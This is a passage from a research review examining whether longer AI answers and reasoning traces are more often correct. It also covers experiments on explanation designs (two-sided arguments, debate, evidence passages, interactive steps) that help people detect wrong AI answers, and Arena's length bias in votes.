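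Two additions would help explain a length effect. The researchers could tell half the participants that a coin toss had decided the length of each explanation, which would test the Bayesian account. They could also recruit specialists to judge answers in their own field. Wood and colleagues' results suggest that padding should sway specialists less than nonspecialists.

The side-by-side group would show whether people can prefer one version of an explanation but have more confidence in another. If most of that group chose the 40-word version, while people who saw one version at a time were more confident in the 120-word version, Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges and Steyvers and colleagues' participants could have been responding to length in the same way.

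## Whether longer AI answers are in fact more often right

Readers are justified in trusting long answers more than short ones only if long answers are more often right. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) found that when models were told to be brief, their long answers were less often right than their short ones. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, asked for a single phrase if possible, and counted any response of more than three words as verbose.

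Zhang and colleagues use the term *verbosity compensation* for this habit of giving an answer that could be shortened without losing information, even when asked to be concise. They compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure. One model, asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the right answer was bunny costumes. Another, asked for the size of a dataset, replied only that it was very large.

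The researchers scored each response by the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in it. This favours verbose responses, which have more chances to include the right words, but concise ones still scored higher on all five sets of questions:

| Questions about | Concise responses | Verbose responses |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 62.8% | 42.4% |
| Several long documents | 50.5% | 41.9% |
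| Books and film scripts | 39.0% | 29.7% |
| A fact in the middle of 30 documents | 54.6% | 45.3% |
| Academic and professional subjects | 65.8% | 53.1% |

These figures are averages over the 14 models. Concise responses scored higher than verbose ones in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. In the other seven, verbose responses scored up to 9 points higher.

In the four models examined, uncertainty also rose with response length, most sharply at around three words. The researchers suggest that when a model is uncertain, no informative first word stands out. The model may then start with something safer, such as repeating part of the question, and need more words to finish the sentence.

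Part of the gap in accuracy comes from the choice of questions. If every correct answer has at most three words, a longer response must contain something other than the correct answer. The result therefore applies to requests for a name or a number, and is weak evidence about paragraphs of explanation.

### Three ways to compare lengths

Zhang and colleagues compared one model's responses to different questions. Researchers can also compare different models on the same questions, or one model's repeated attempts at a single question. These comparisons can disagree, as an invented example shows. Each of three models gives half of its answers at one length and half at another, and the table shows the share that are right:

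| | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words | 400 words | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | – | – | 50% |
| Model B | – | 80% | 60% | – | 70% |
| Model C | – | – | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| All three models | 60% | 60% | 77.5% | 85% | 70% |

Each model is less accurate when it gives longer answers, but models that write more on average are more accurate overall. Accuracy therefore rises with length when answers from all the models are pooled, which could lead readers to wrongly prefer Model B's long answers to its short ones. A 200-word answer from Model B has an 80% chance of being right, compared with 40% for one from Model A.

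It also matters whether researchers measure the visible answer or the reasoning trace. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares the visible answers that Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave with and without a trace. With a trace, the smallest model's median answer was 16 words longer, while the larger models' medians stayed about the same or fell slightly. A model can evidently reason at length and still give a short reply, so users who see only the reply may not know how long the trace was.

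### One model, different questions

Reasoning traces tend to be longer when the answer is wrong. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) gave three recent open-weight models 1,000 questions from each of four standard tests, covering general knowledge, trivia, olympiad maths and graduate-level subjects. The median trace for a wrong answer was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median trace for a right one, depending on the test. But the lengths overlapped a lot, so many long traces led to right answers.

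Those ratios pool the three models, so they could partly reflect a less accurate model that writes more. The AUCs avoid this problem because the researchers also report them for each model separately. Length alone, with shorter traces counted as more likely to be right, gave an average AUC of 0.69, and the three models ranged from 0.68 to 0.70. People who read default explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had AUCs of about 0.6, though with different models and questions.

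Braun and colleagues also compared outputs of similar length. The AUC for length then fell to 0.52, as expected when length hardly varies. The AUC for a measure of how unsure the model was about each next word fell only from 0.67 to 0.66. The model's probabilities therefore contain information about errors beyond what length provides.

How well length predicts whether an answer is right depends heavily on the kind of question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight set-ups of open-weight models, four with reasoning traces and four without. The AUC for length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on maths problems with open-ended answers, and from 0.521, barely better than chance, to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

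The maths result also holds for text that users can see. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, length predicted whether an answer was right about as well for models without a reasoning trace (average AUC 0.878) as for those with one (0.872). It did best on Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with no special training in reasoning, which puts its working in the answer. With models like this, an unusually long worked solution suggests the answer may be wrong.

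Althoubi reports that length transfers poorly as a signal of whether an answer is right. In all eight set-ups, its AUC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four tests taken together than on MATH-500, and in six set-ups no other signal lost more. But two of those four tests are multiple choice, and length reached its highest AUC, 0.965, on one of the two that are not, a maths competition. The drop may therefore be due more to the format of the answers than to unfamiliar questions.

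Models can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly by luck. Althoubi estimates that 53% of one model's correct answers on a hard science test were lucky guesses. Nothing in a model's output can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even an ideal signal of correctness would reach an AUC of only 0.735 on that test.

Models also differ in what a long trace means. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, collected 450 traces from each of four reasoning models on MATH-500 problems, sorted them by length and divided them into ten equal groups. The table combines those groups:

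| | Typical trace, in words | Right, shorter half | Right, longer half | Right, longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 470 | 88% | 71% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 1,140 | 84% | 59% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 1,320 | 84% | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2,230 | 87% | 75% | 84% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that longer traces are more often wrong in the first two models, which write long traces when they are struggling, but that length has almost no relationship with accuracy in Qwen3, which routinely checks and rephrases its work. The table only partly supports this. The longer half of traces was less accurate in all four models, by 12 to 25 points, and the models differ clearly only in the longest tenth, which has just 45 traces per model.

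The exact figures may also be unreliable. The accuracies for R1-Distill-7B imply 320 right answers, but the count elsewhere in the paper is 261. The researchers capped the traces at 8,192 tokens, so some of the longest may have ended before the model reached an answer.

The same pattern appears in chemistry. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of reasoning about molecular structure, reports that the ten best models all wrote more on questions they got wrong every time than on questions they got right every time.

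Hard questions probably explain much of the link between longer answers and errors, because they need more work and models fail them more often. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) reports that models failed more often on maths problems with longer reference solutions, with a correlation of 0.32. Those solutions come with the problems, so the correlation can't be due to models writing more when they get stuck.

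If a long answer means that the question was hard for the model, its length is still evidence about the chance of an error. The reader learns less from it if the question already looked hard.

### Repeated attempts at one question

Comparing several attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty, and longer attempts still tend to be wrong more often. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten reasoning models each answer about 500 maths and science questions 16 times, then compared each reasoning trace with the average for its question. For most models, shorter traces were more often right, especially on the harder maths problems. Results were mixed on the easier ones, where some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces. *Re²* (2026) also reports a negative correlation between length and accuracy within individual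 problems, using 128 responses to each.

The longer attempts seem to go wrong because of false starts. Feng and colleagues had another model mark the abandoned steps in each reasoning trace, and their share of the trace predicted errors more consistently than length did. Deleting these steps from failed traces raised accuracy substantially, so they had apparently kept misleading the model after it abandoned them. *Re²* reports that the trouble often starts early, since continuing from just the first fifth of most wrong responses made a right answer significantly less likely.

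If false starts are the cause, length should stop mattering when two attempts follow the same plan. Wang and Reid (2026) tested this with 25 models in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* They sampled each model many times on the same question, then paired a shorter attempt with one at least 1.5 times as long, using an AI judge to decide whether the two followed the same plan. In ordinary samples from one small Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. The relationship almost disappeared when the plan was held fixed.

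Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer attempt at a MATH-500 problem was right 0.5 percentage points less often than the shorter one, with a 95% interval from 1.0 points less to no difference. With a second AI judge, the gap was 0.7 points.

There were exceptions in both directions, depending on the model and the judge. Longer attempts by the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were right 1.9 percentage points more often in the first judge's pairs and 3.2 points more often in the second's. On easier school maths, longer attempts by Mistral-7B, a small model without reasoning training, were right 7.9 points more often. For models without reasoning training on MATH-500, one judge's pairs showed no clear effect, while the other's showed that longer attempts were right 2.4 points less often.

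Wang and Reid also found that when the longer attempt succeeded and the shorter one failed, the extra text was more likely to include checking, such as putting the answer back into the problem. Elaboration and restatement made no difference for any group of models, so padding seems neither to help nor to harm a model's reasoning.

Braun and colleagues made the same point with an extreme test. They filled Gemma 4's trace with counting (1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 20,000 tokens) before it answered easy questions such as the colour of snow, and its preferred answer did not change.

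The same-plan result is only a limited counterexample. It suggests that extra words don't cause errors, but a reader who sees one answer can't compare it with others that follow the same plan. If false starts make some attempts both longer and worse, length is still a sign that an answer may be wrong.

### Different models on the same questions

Comparisons between models can show the opposite pattern. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 413 questions about American law, along with tools for searching the web and court decisions. Models that wrote longer final answers were more often right, with a correlation of about 0.7. With only 13 models, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9.

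The link between length and score probably comes from the models' ability more than from length itself. GPT-5.5 had the second-best score, 40.0%, with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.5% with about 2,320 words. The reference answers by practising lawyers averaged 536 words. In a sample of the models' answers, the researchers found that the extra length was mostly headings, background and explanations of undisputed points.

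The scoring may also have favoured longer answers. An answer counted as right only if it met every item on a checklist, which averaged 9.4 items. A short answer is more likely to miss one, even if everything in it is true. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest score, 12.6%, and was the only model that wrote less than the lawyers, at about 350 words. Some of its failures could be omissions rather than false statements, though omissions also matter to a client.

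Models that write longer outputs also aren't always more accurate. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4 got 78.9% of basic maths questions right with an average of 379 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, got 72.2% right with an average of about 6,066 tokens.

A radiology study directly tested whether the length of an answer indicates that it is right, and found almost no relationship. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had 34 models answer 169 multiple-choice questions, first unaided and then with a report of relevant medical evidence.

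| | Median length, right answers | Median length, wrong answers | AUC if longer means right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 280 tokens | 256 tokens | 0.52 |
| Question and evidence report | 660 tokens | 668 tokens | 0.50 |

The AUCs are converted from the paper's effect sizes. With more than 5,700 responses per condition, the study could detect even the tiny difference in the first row (p = 0.020), but an AUC of 0.52 is useless for judging a particular answer.

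However, Farajiamiri and colleagues pooled all 34 models, whose unaided accuracy ranged from 37% to 88%. If the better models wrote more, but each model also wrote more when it was wrong, the two patterns could cancel out. The study therefore shows that length is a poor guide when the reader doesn't know which model wrote the answer, but it can't rule out a useful relationship between length and accuracy within one model.

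### One answer from one model

Chatbot users mostly see one answer from one model, and they can't tell how long its other attempts would have been. But they might know how long that model's answers to similar questions usually are. If an answer is much longer than usual, the evidence from single models mostly supports doubting it more.

How strongly the length of a reasoning trace is related to accuracy depends on the model and the task. In Zhai and colleagues' data on competition maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 80% of the time overall, but only 44% of the time when its trace was in its longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right 81% of the time overall and 84% of the time when its trace was in its longest tenth, but that 3-point rise is too small to mean anything with 45 traces.

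Word count alone is not enough for this inference. A 1,000-word trace is longer than about 70% of DeepSeek-R1's traces on those problems but shorter than about 75% of Qwen3's. A user who didn't know how long each model's traces usually are could easily misinterpret that length.

Users who see only the final answer have less information for judging whether it is right. They have some reason to doubt a long worked solution to a maths problem, or a rambling reply to a request for a name or a date. For multiple-choice questions, length ranges from useless to moderately informative. Althoubi notes that some of the higher figures are inflated, because responses that never clearly chose an option counted as wrong and tended to be long. A reader could spot those responses without considering their length.

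I found no good measurements of whether a single model's longer answers are more often right in the ordinary case, where it explains a factual answer in a few paragraphs. The length of such answers may mostly reflect the user's request or the product's settings.

This evidence gives readers little reason to trust a given model's answer more because it is longer, as readers did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Trusting length is most defensible when choosing between answers from unknown models, because the longer answer may come from the stronger model. But in the legal test, a reader who preferred longer answers would have picked Claude Sonnet 4.6 over GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 was right slightly more often and used less than half as many words.

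## Trials of explanation designs meant to expose wrong answers

Because an answer's length is a poor guide to whether it is right, some researchers have redesigned explanations to help readers spot mistakes. They have added arguments against the answer, shown the evidence behind it, split the reasoning into steps and asked the reader questions. A useful design should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without an equal drop in the right answers they accept. A label reading "this may be wrong" could fail that test by making people doubt right and wrong answers alike, the reverse of Ann's acceptance shift.

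As with Ann's shift, the effect on people's decisions also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that a design lowers acceptance of wrong answers by ΔF and of right answers by ΔH, and that the AI is right with probability p. If accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one both count as correct decisions, the design produces more of them when

$$p < \frac{\Delta F}{\Delta F + \Delta H}$$

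A design that cuts acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points and of right answers by 10 would help only if the AI were right less than two thirds of the time.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates online and used maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

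The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace in under 250 words, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why it might be correct and why it might not. A second DeepSeek model wrote the explanations in at most 250 words per side. The signal detection measures in the last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

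| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

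On these figures, the two-sided design passes. People who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw only the answer. The differences are small in absolute terms, at seven judgements out of 96 in each direction. (The percentages imply that 24 people, not 25, supplied the data for each of these two groups.)

People accepted 57.3% of answers with the two-sided text and 66.0% with the one-sided text, even though the two-sided text could be twice as long. Longer text evidently doesn't raise acceptance when the added words are arguments against the answer.

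### Checking the conclusions against the figures

In Palod and colleagues' trial, people who saw the full trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. They were as accurate as the two-sided group, and their d′ was slightly higher. The summary group also did better than the answer-only group on both right and wrong answers, a pattern the paper attributes to the two-sided design alone. These results contradict the paper's conclusions that only the two-sided design improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces persuaded people regardless of whether the answer was right.

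The statistical evidence is also thin. The researchers' regression gives p = 0.032 for the difference in accuracy between the two-sided and answer-only groups, but the 95% interval for the raw difference, given in the appendix, runs from 2.6 points worse to 17.0 points better. The two-sided group differed significantly from the one-sided group in acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.017), but not from the answer-only group (p = 0.156) or the full-trace group (p = 0.139). Even the difference from the one-sided group looks uncertain, because the paper's interval for its standardised size includes zero.

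The paper's main measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

By this measure, all four kinds of text lowered false trust compared with the answer alone. The two-sided group did best, at 40.9%, while the full-trace group was at 41.9% and the answer-only group at 47.3%. The paper nevertheless reports that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust.

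False trust does not count the right answers that people reject. Someone who accepts only one of eight answers has a false trust of zero if that answer is right. The measure also depends on how many wrong answers the researchers include. If 95% of R1's answers had been right, the answer-only group's false trust would have been about 4.5%, even if they had judged right and wrong answers exactly as before. At that accuracy, the full-trace group would have made correct decisions about 74% of the time and the two-sided group about 67%, because the full-trace group accepted more right answers.

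Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, accuracy was 58.9% with the full trace, 57.0% with the summary, 56.7% with two sides, 51.2% with one side and 46.7% with the answer alone. False trust was also lowest with the full trace. The two-sided design did best when people thought they might solve the problem given more time, with 64.0% accuracy against 61.7% for the trace. These subgroups are all small, but the results don't suggest that two-sided text works best for the readers who most need help.

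Participants called the one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time, the two-sided ones 72.4% and the full traces 56.5%. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged more answers correctly when they didn't (66.7%, against 55.8%). However, they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

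### Both sides of a factual claim

Si and colleagues had tested two-sided text earlier, in their experiment on claims based on Wikipedia. The claims came from a game in which players write statements designed to fool other players. Five groups of 16 people took part, and each person judged 20 claims. One group had no help, and another saw a one-sided paragraph from ChatGPT. A third saw two ChatGPT paragraphs side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. A fourth saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and the fifth saw the passages together with the one-sided paragraph.

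The next table shows how often people reached the same verdict as ChatGPT's one-sided paragraph, whether or not they had seen it:

| | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One-sided paragraph | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two-sided paragraphs | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
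| Passages and one-sided paragraph | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

The two-sided version cut agreement with ChatGPT's mistakes by 21 points and agreement with its correct verdicts by 14. Both changes were statistically significant. By the formula above, they would raise overall accuracy only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time, and it was right on about 78% of the claims. Overall accuracy was 74% with the one-sided paragraph and about 69% (calculated from the table) with the two-sided version.

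Researchers sometimes call such text *contrastive*, but the word also has another meaning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a contrastive explanation argues for the AI's answer by telling readers why the AI chose it instead of the one they were likely to choose.

### Better arguments or just more caution?

Explanations that argue both for and against an answer could help people spot wrong answers, if the case against is stronger when the answer is wrong. They could also act as a general warning, making people accept fewer answers whether right or wrong.

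In Si and colleagues' experiment, sensitivity (d′) was barely different between one-sided and two-sided explanations, while the response criterion (c) rose by about 0.5. This looks like a general fall in acceptance. The researchers had also removed ChatGPT's verdict from the two-sided version, so people could no longer follow it. Losing a recommendation that is usually right would reduce agreement even if the second paragraph added nothing useful.

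Palod and colleagues kept the answer visible and included a group that saw only the answer, which makes their comparison more informative. Compared with the answer alone, two-sided text raised d′ by 0.38 and left c almost unchanged, as would be expected if the content helped. Compared with one-sided text, however, it raised d′ by only 0.10 and c by 0.23, so most of that change was in caution. A rough calculation suggests that a difference in d′ between two groups of this size would need to be about 0.5 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and neither experiment can settle the question.

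The content of the arguments could help readers judge an answer. In the published example from Palod and colleagues, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half, but didn't identify any mistake in the answer. An attentive reader could take the lack of a specific objection as a sign that the answer was right.

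Some of Si and colleagues' participants used a similar clue. In 26.9% of the explanations they gave for their two-sided judgements, they said that both paragraphs supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. Other arguments were easy to recognise as weak. For example, the paragraph against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons cited a count of 14 as its objection.

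More often, in 41.8% of cases, people chose the side that seemed more convincing, which is risky when a model can argue well for a falsehood. In one example, ChatGPT supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by making up that he ranked third for career wins. The opposing paragraph correctly put him fifth. Both paragraphs were fluent, so a reader who knew nothing about baseball could not tell which was right.

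A better test would give one group specific objections to each answer and another group general warnings of the same length, such as a reminder that models often slip in algebra. If the two groups matched in the share of right answers they accepted and in the share of wrong answers they accepted, the specific objections would be working only as a general warning.

The content of a one-sided explanation can also help readers who are able to check it, as in the law school test experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Students who saw ChatGPT's ordinary explanations got 72.5% right, while ChatGPT alone got 60%.

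### Debate

Debate extends two-sided text by letting the two sides respond to each other. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues its case to the judge. Every type of judge, human or AI, was more accurate with debate. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether debate made people reject more false claims, accept more true ones, or both.

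*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate helps people, but with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy after a debate was no different from accuracy after hearing one adviser. When the researchers gave the AI judges accurate or mistaken beliefs beforehand, debate pushed each group further towards what it already believed. In one version, accuracy rose by 2.0 points for the well-informed judges and fell by 5.1 points for the misinformed ones. In another, the well-informed judges gained 7.6 points and the misinformed ones lost 9.1.

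A person with a firm but mistaken view might also pick out the arguments in a debate that support it. But the paper's human judges did not behave like its AI judges, and someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have no firm view to defend.

### Showing the evidence

Another approach is to show readers the evidence and let them reach their own conclusion. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people given Wikipedia passages agreed with ChatGPT's mistakes 46% of the time, compared with 65% for people given its one-sided paragraph. The group with passages also took longer, at 2.5 minutes per claim instead of 1.0. That was still too little time to read all ten passages carefully, since they averaged 188 words each and would take nearly eight minutes at 240 words a minute.

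Adding ChatGPT's paragraph to the passages restored agreement with its correct verdicts to 87%, but raised agreement with its mistakes from 46% to 57%. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added explanations to sources. Reading both took 2.7 minutes, so the paragraph didn't save people the time of looking at the passages.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 162 people. Participants checked answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The last two rows are estimates calculated from the paper's overall acceptance and accuracy figures, assuming that exactly 30%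 of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. People shown AI explanations accepted nearly every right answer and most of the wrong ones, while people shown passages rejected about four in five wrong answers and about one in six right ones. Estimated d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups, so the designs mainly changed how readily people accepted answers.

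For short answers such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups, but for answers that summarised several parts of the article, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. Irons and colleagues suggest that a few passages may leave out what readers need to check a summary, and that people who can't confirm an answer may prefer to reject it.

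The instructions probably increased reliance on the AI explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not. In fact, they had asked the model to justify each answer, although some of its explanations disputed the answer anyway. It was reasonable to trust what looked like an independent check, and people might be warier of an explanation they knew was one-sided.

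### Lower trust, same behaviour

Making evidence available doesn't ensure that people act on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits an AI's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them up. It shows readers which of the answer's claims the papers support and which relevant claims the answer leaves out. In the experiment, 26 NASA researchers edited AI drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration research, using PaperTrail for one task and an interface with ordinary source links for another.

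With PaperTrail, average trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.015). But participants left about as much of the draft unchanged as they did with source links. Their reliance scores were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with source links, where 1 means no edits (p = 0.313). They also found PaperTrail harder to use. More than half mentioned the time limit, a suggested 20 minutes per task, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

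The reliance score can't show whether PaperTrail helped people catch errors. Someone who checks a sentence and finds it sound leaves it unchanged, just like someone who never checks. The score also counts a corrected error no more than a change of style. Counting the errors left in the final drafts would have been a more direct test. The experiment shows that people can become more suspicious of an AI without editing its text more.

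*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface meant to make long reasoning traces easier to follow. It divides a trace into labelled phases with short summaries, which readers can expand to see the original text. Eighteen people used two versions of the interface and a plain-text trace, with one problem for each format. With ReTrace, they wrote better summaries of the model's strategy and found the work less demanding, but they weren't significantly faster.

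Participants' judgements of whether the final answer was correct hardly differed: 17 of 18 were right with plain text, and 17 and 16 with the two versions of ReTrace. But the problems were too easy. One asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which people could check without reading the trace. The experiment therefore leaves open whether understanding a trace better helps readers catch a wrong answer.

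### Steps, highlights and questions

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested error detection more directly, also with school maths. Each of 125 people checked ten worked solutions in one of four formats. The interactive formats showed the same reasoning as the plain text, but added a summary of the problem, gave each quantity its own colour and let readers move through the steps.

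| | Error detection | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in interactive steps | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

People found more errors in slightly less time, and the reasoning was not any longer. This is encouraging, but the solutions came from a set of 450 faulty ones and only 50 correct ones. Someone who rejected every solution would judge about 90% of them correctly, although participants also had to identify the faulty step. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether interactive formats help people accept correct answers. The faulty solutions also contained deliberate errors in arithmetic and logic that most adults could find, unlike a false fact about an unfamiliar subject.

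The effect of highlighting depends on what it marks. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, cite an experiment in which highlighting the facts behind each reasoning step helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive. They also cite a study of programmers in which highlighting the code to which the model had assigned the lowest probability helped less than highlighting the code that people were most likely to need to edit. This may be because a model can split its probability between two equally good wordings and assign a high probability to a mistake.

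Other ways of showing uncertainty have had mixed results. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which uncertainty cues reduced overreliance or helped people catch errors. In another experiment they describe, marking uncertain words reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them decide when to rely on the AI. In the law school test experiment by Cohen and colleagues, showing students the model's probabilities didn't improve accuracy, which was 47.0%, versus 48.5% with the answer alone.

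*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts displays of certainty with methods that prompt people to weigh the evidence themselves. One such method is to ask the reader questions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who discussed news stories with an AI over four weeks. Those whose conversations included more guided questions were better at spotting fake news before the AI helped them (r = 0.46), while those whose AI gave away the answer at the start were worse (r = −0.31).

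These correlations don't show that questions work, because people who were already good at judging news may have had different conversations with the AI. The paper also found no lasting improvement in people's skills, and it measured how well they judged news without help, not whether they noticed when the AI was wrong. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive questions or an ordinary explanation, then compare how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.

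### What each design costs

Some of these designs require much more reading than others. The table includes only designs with figures for both right and wrong answers, and compares each with the ordinary one-sided explanation from the same experiment. The last column applies the formula from the start of the section.

| | What the reader gets instead | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Better if the AI is right less than |
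|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided text, Palod and colleagues | Up to 500 words instead of 250 | 11 points fewer | 6 points fewer | 64% of the time |
| Two-sided text, Si and colleagues | Two paragraphs instead of one, and no verdict | 21 points fewer | 14 points fewer | 60% |
| Passages, Si and colleagues | About 1,900 words, and 2.5 minutes instead of 1.0 | 19 points fewer | 8 points fewer | 70% |
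| Passages, Irons and colleagues | Three paragraphs, and 33 seconds instead of 25 | About 40 points fewer | About 14 points fewer | 74% |

All four comparisons pass the basic test, because acceptance of wrong answers fell more than acceptance of right ones. But many current models are right more often than the thresholds in the last column, at least on ordinary questions, and readers of those models' answers would make more correct decisions with the one-sided explanation. The full traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment avoided this trade-off, since readers accepted wrong answers 4 points less often and right answers 1 point more often, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

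The thresholds assume that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the thresholds rise to between 94% and 97%. Two-sided text or retrieved passages could then be worth the extra reading even with a fairly accurate model.

A product could also vary the design by answer. Si and colleagues suggest showing the explanation when it is likely to be right and the retrieved passages when it is likely to be wrong. This requires a way to tell the two cases apart. A model's own confidence may help, since it did this better than readers could in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Readers would then spend the extra minute and a half mainly on the answers that most need checking, but they would still get a persuasive explanation whenever the model was confidently wrong.

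## Length in real conversations and public votes

Records of ordinary use show how people react to answers they have some reason to want, whereas in experiments researchers choose the questions and participants may care little about the answers. But researchers who study these records can't know exactly what people were looking for, and they mostly can't see what people believe. A user who moves on to the next question may be convinced, may be doubtful but busy, or may have checked the answer elsewhere. The length of real answers isn't randomly assigned either, so a longer answer may also be more complete or come from a better model.

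### How votes become a length coefficient

The largest public record comes from Arena, a website first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one. Arena reports more than 82 million votes.

To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor a single strength score and predicts each contest from the difference between two scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, added the style of the two answers to this calculation:

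$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,z + \text{formatting terms}$$

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and L_A and L_B are the lengths of their answers. The length term z is (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B), standardised so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the votes. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The formatting terms compare headings, lists and bold text in the same way.

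The length coefficient γ is the change in the log odds of winning when an answer is one standard deviation longer, with the models' strengths and the formatting held fixed. LMSYS estimated it at 0.249, which multiplies the odds by about 1.28. Between two equally strong models, the longer answer would therefore win 56% of the time instead of 50%. If one standard deviation were a relative difference of 0.3, for example, the longer answer would have nearly twice as many tokens as the shorter one.

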